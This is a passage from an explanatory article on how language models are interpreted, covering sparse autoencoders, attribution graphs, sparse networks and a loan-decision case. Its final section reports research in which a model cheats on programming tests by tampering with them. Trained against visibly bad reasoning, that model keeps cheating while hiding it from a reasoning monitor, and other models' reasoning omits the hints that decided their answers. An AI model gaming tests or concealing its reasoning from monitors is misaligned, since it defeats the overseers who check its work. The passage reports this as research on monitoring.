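The second term penalises using many directions at once. Suppose the autoencoder has learned one direction of length 1 for each of the three concepts. It can rebuild (1, 1) from C alone with f = 1.41, or from A and B with f = 1 each, for a total of 2. C alone has the lower penalty, so the autoencoder uses C, which is correct when C is present but wrong when A and B occur together.

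Researchers then name each direction, or feature, based on the texts that activate it most strongly. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for drawing these connections in an attribution graph and applied it to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin".

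The researchers trained a set of sparse features to imitate the calculations inside the model's layers. For the Dallas prompt, they added a correction wherever the imitation was wrong, so that the copy's output matched the model's exactly. They also held constant the model's attention, which moves information between word positions. With attention constant, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier features. If a "Texas" feature has a value of 4 and its connection to an "Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to the "Austin" feature's input. The researchers calculated all these contributions, deleted the weak ones and grouped similar features under one name.

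In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for state capitals to raise the score of "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut as well as the two-step route. To test the graph, the team replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph predicted this result, which is much better evidence for it than its plausibility.

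Holding attention fixed hides why information moves from one place to another, and sometimes that is what people want to know. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Circuits Updates*. They gave 129 questions with two possible answers to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

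Features that detect harm in the prompt interacted with a refusal feature, and this reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%, restoring 58 of the 67 lost answers. The researchers call this work preliminary. It explains one narrow behaviour unusually well, but the questions were short and had known answers, and the team already knew which behaviour it wanted to explain.

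### How much do these methods capture?

Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words could take a person several hours. When sparse features replaced the original calculations in a smaller test model, without corrections, the most likely next token stayed the same only about half the time.

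The loss of performance can be larger than it looks. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. The autoencoder therefore left out information that was important to the model's performance. Autoencoders have improved since then, but an explanation based on their features still omits whatever they fail to reconstruct.

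The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Madsen and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which autoencoders that started from different random numbers found different features. Some with random features did as well as fully trained ones on common tests. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these criticisms, but Anthropic's researchers also report difficulties. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that even perfect features wouldn't make the connections readable. Features share a limited number of channels, so two that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. A reader would mistake this useless weight for part of the model's reasoning.

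### Networks with few connections

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this tangle by training small language models in which almost all the weights had to be zero, so each unit connected to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest set of units that could do a simple task.

One task was to end a piece of text in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. In one model, a few units detect the opening mark and whether it is single or double. Attention then copies that information to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. The model could still do the task when researchers removed everything except these few connections, and it failed when they removed the connections themselves. On average, the sets of units needed for a task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted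 text equally well.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to reading a language model's calculation like a program. But the tasks were very simple, and such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so a bank couldn't use one to assess a loan application.

### The field in late 2026

Several leading groups have given up full reverse-engineering as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team there had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within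 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour that a model's written output doesn't reveal and finding the causes of incidents.

Researchers are still trying to look inside models. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that explainability papers at a yearly workshop on trustworthy language technology rose from 2 in 2025 to 13 in 2026, mainly because of work on models' internals. Der, Kamath and Thompson were still developing sparse autoencoders at Anthropic in June (*Circuits Updates*, 2026). Other tools are designed for a quick reading instead of a full account. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved "lens" that lists the concepts represented in a model's middle layers (*Circuits Updates*, 2026). For the Dallas prompt, a good lens should show "Texas", which never appears in the answer.

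Some researchers now think neural networks are less tangled than they seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can understand most single units even in models with trillions of weights. One well-known unit in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no units in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of them became so after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. If this is right, many of the apparent mixtures came from poor designs and weak tools, and researchers can study the original units without an autoencoder.

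*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous testingthewaters, summarises a related result from Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92% of unit activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%, so the model seems to rely mainly on a small share of its units at a time. But a 2.9% higher loss is also what one would expect from about 40% less computing, based on the small ordinary models that Guide Labs trained, where loss fell roughly in proportion to computing raised to the power −0.06. The post adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's finding applies to models whose designs are secret.

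Knowing what a unit responds to has already proved useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected units detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The units also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

### Checking one decision

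Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide whether to approve a loan, and an applicant who is refused suspects that ethnicity played a part. With Steerling, an investigator could see whether any of the 38 labels for demographic references contributed to the refusal, suppress those that did and run the case again. If the decision changed, the applicant would have strong evidence. Even if none of the labels had contributed, ethnicity could still have affected the decision through an unnamed concept, the remainder, or leakage into a named concept such as the applicant's neighbourhood.

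An investigator who reverse-engineers an ordinary model faces the same imbalance. Finding a feature for ethnicity and showing that it changes the decision would prove that the model uses ethnicity, but failing to find one would prove little when the features reproduce only part of the calculation. The work would also take far too long for a loan file of several thousand words, and it would require access to the model's weights.

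So neither approach yet lets a person check a single consequential output the way a loan officer can check a score from the Duke model. For now, both are better suited to investigations, where specialists have time to test what they find. A quicker way to answer the applicant's question would be to change only the details in the file that suggest ethnicity and see whether the model's answer changes. That test requires access to the model but no knowledge of its internals.

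### Can written reasoning serve instead?

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning that people can read before the model answers. The text has some connection to the calculation, because the model uses the tokens it has already written as input when it produces the next one. If a problem is too hard to solve in a single pass, the model has to write down intermediate results, which then affect the answer.

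This makes written reasoning useful for catching misbehaviour. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when given the first model's reasoning, compared with 60% when given only its actions. But when the researchers trained the first model to avoid reasoning that looked bad, it kept cheating, and the cheating no longer showed in its reasoning.

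The reasoning can also leave out what decided the answer. The same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to the prompts for test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Suppose an improper detail affects 20 of 100 loan decisions, and the written reasoning mentions it in five of those 20. The detail still affects 15 of the other 95 decisions, so finding no mention of it would lower the chance that it affected a decision only from 20% to about 16%.

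Newer models may make this harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one of Lindsey's reasons for inspecting models' internal activity directly.

A reader can also check a model's written reasoning as an argument, regardless of how the model reached its answer. If a model proves a theorem and every step is valid, the theorem is true even if the proof had nothing to do with the model's internal calculation. A loan officer can check part of a loan decision this way, by confirming that the applicant missed two payments and has debts equal to half a year's income. But the officer can judge the step from those facts to a 45% chance of default only by how often such predictions have been right,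 because that step is not a deduction.
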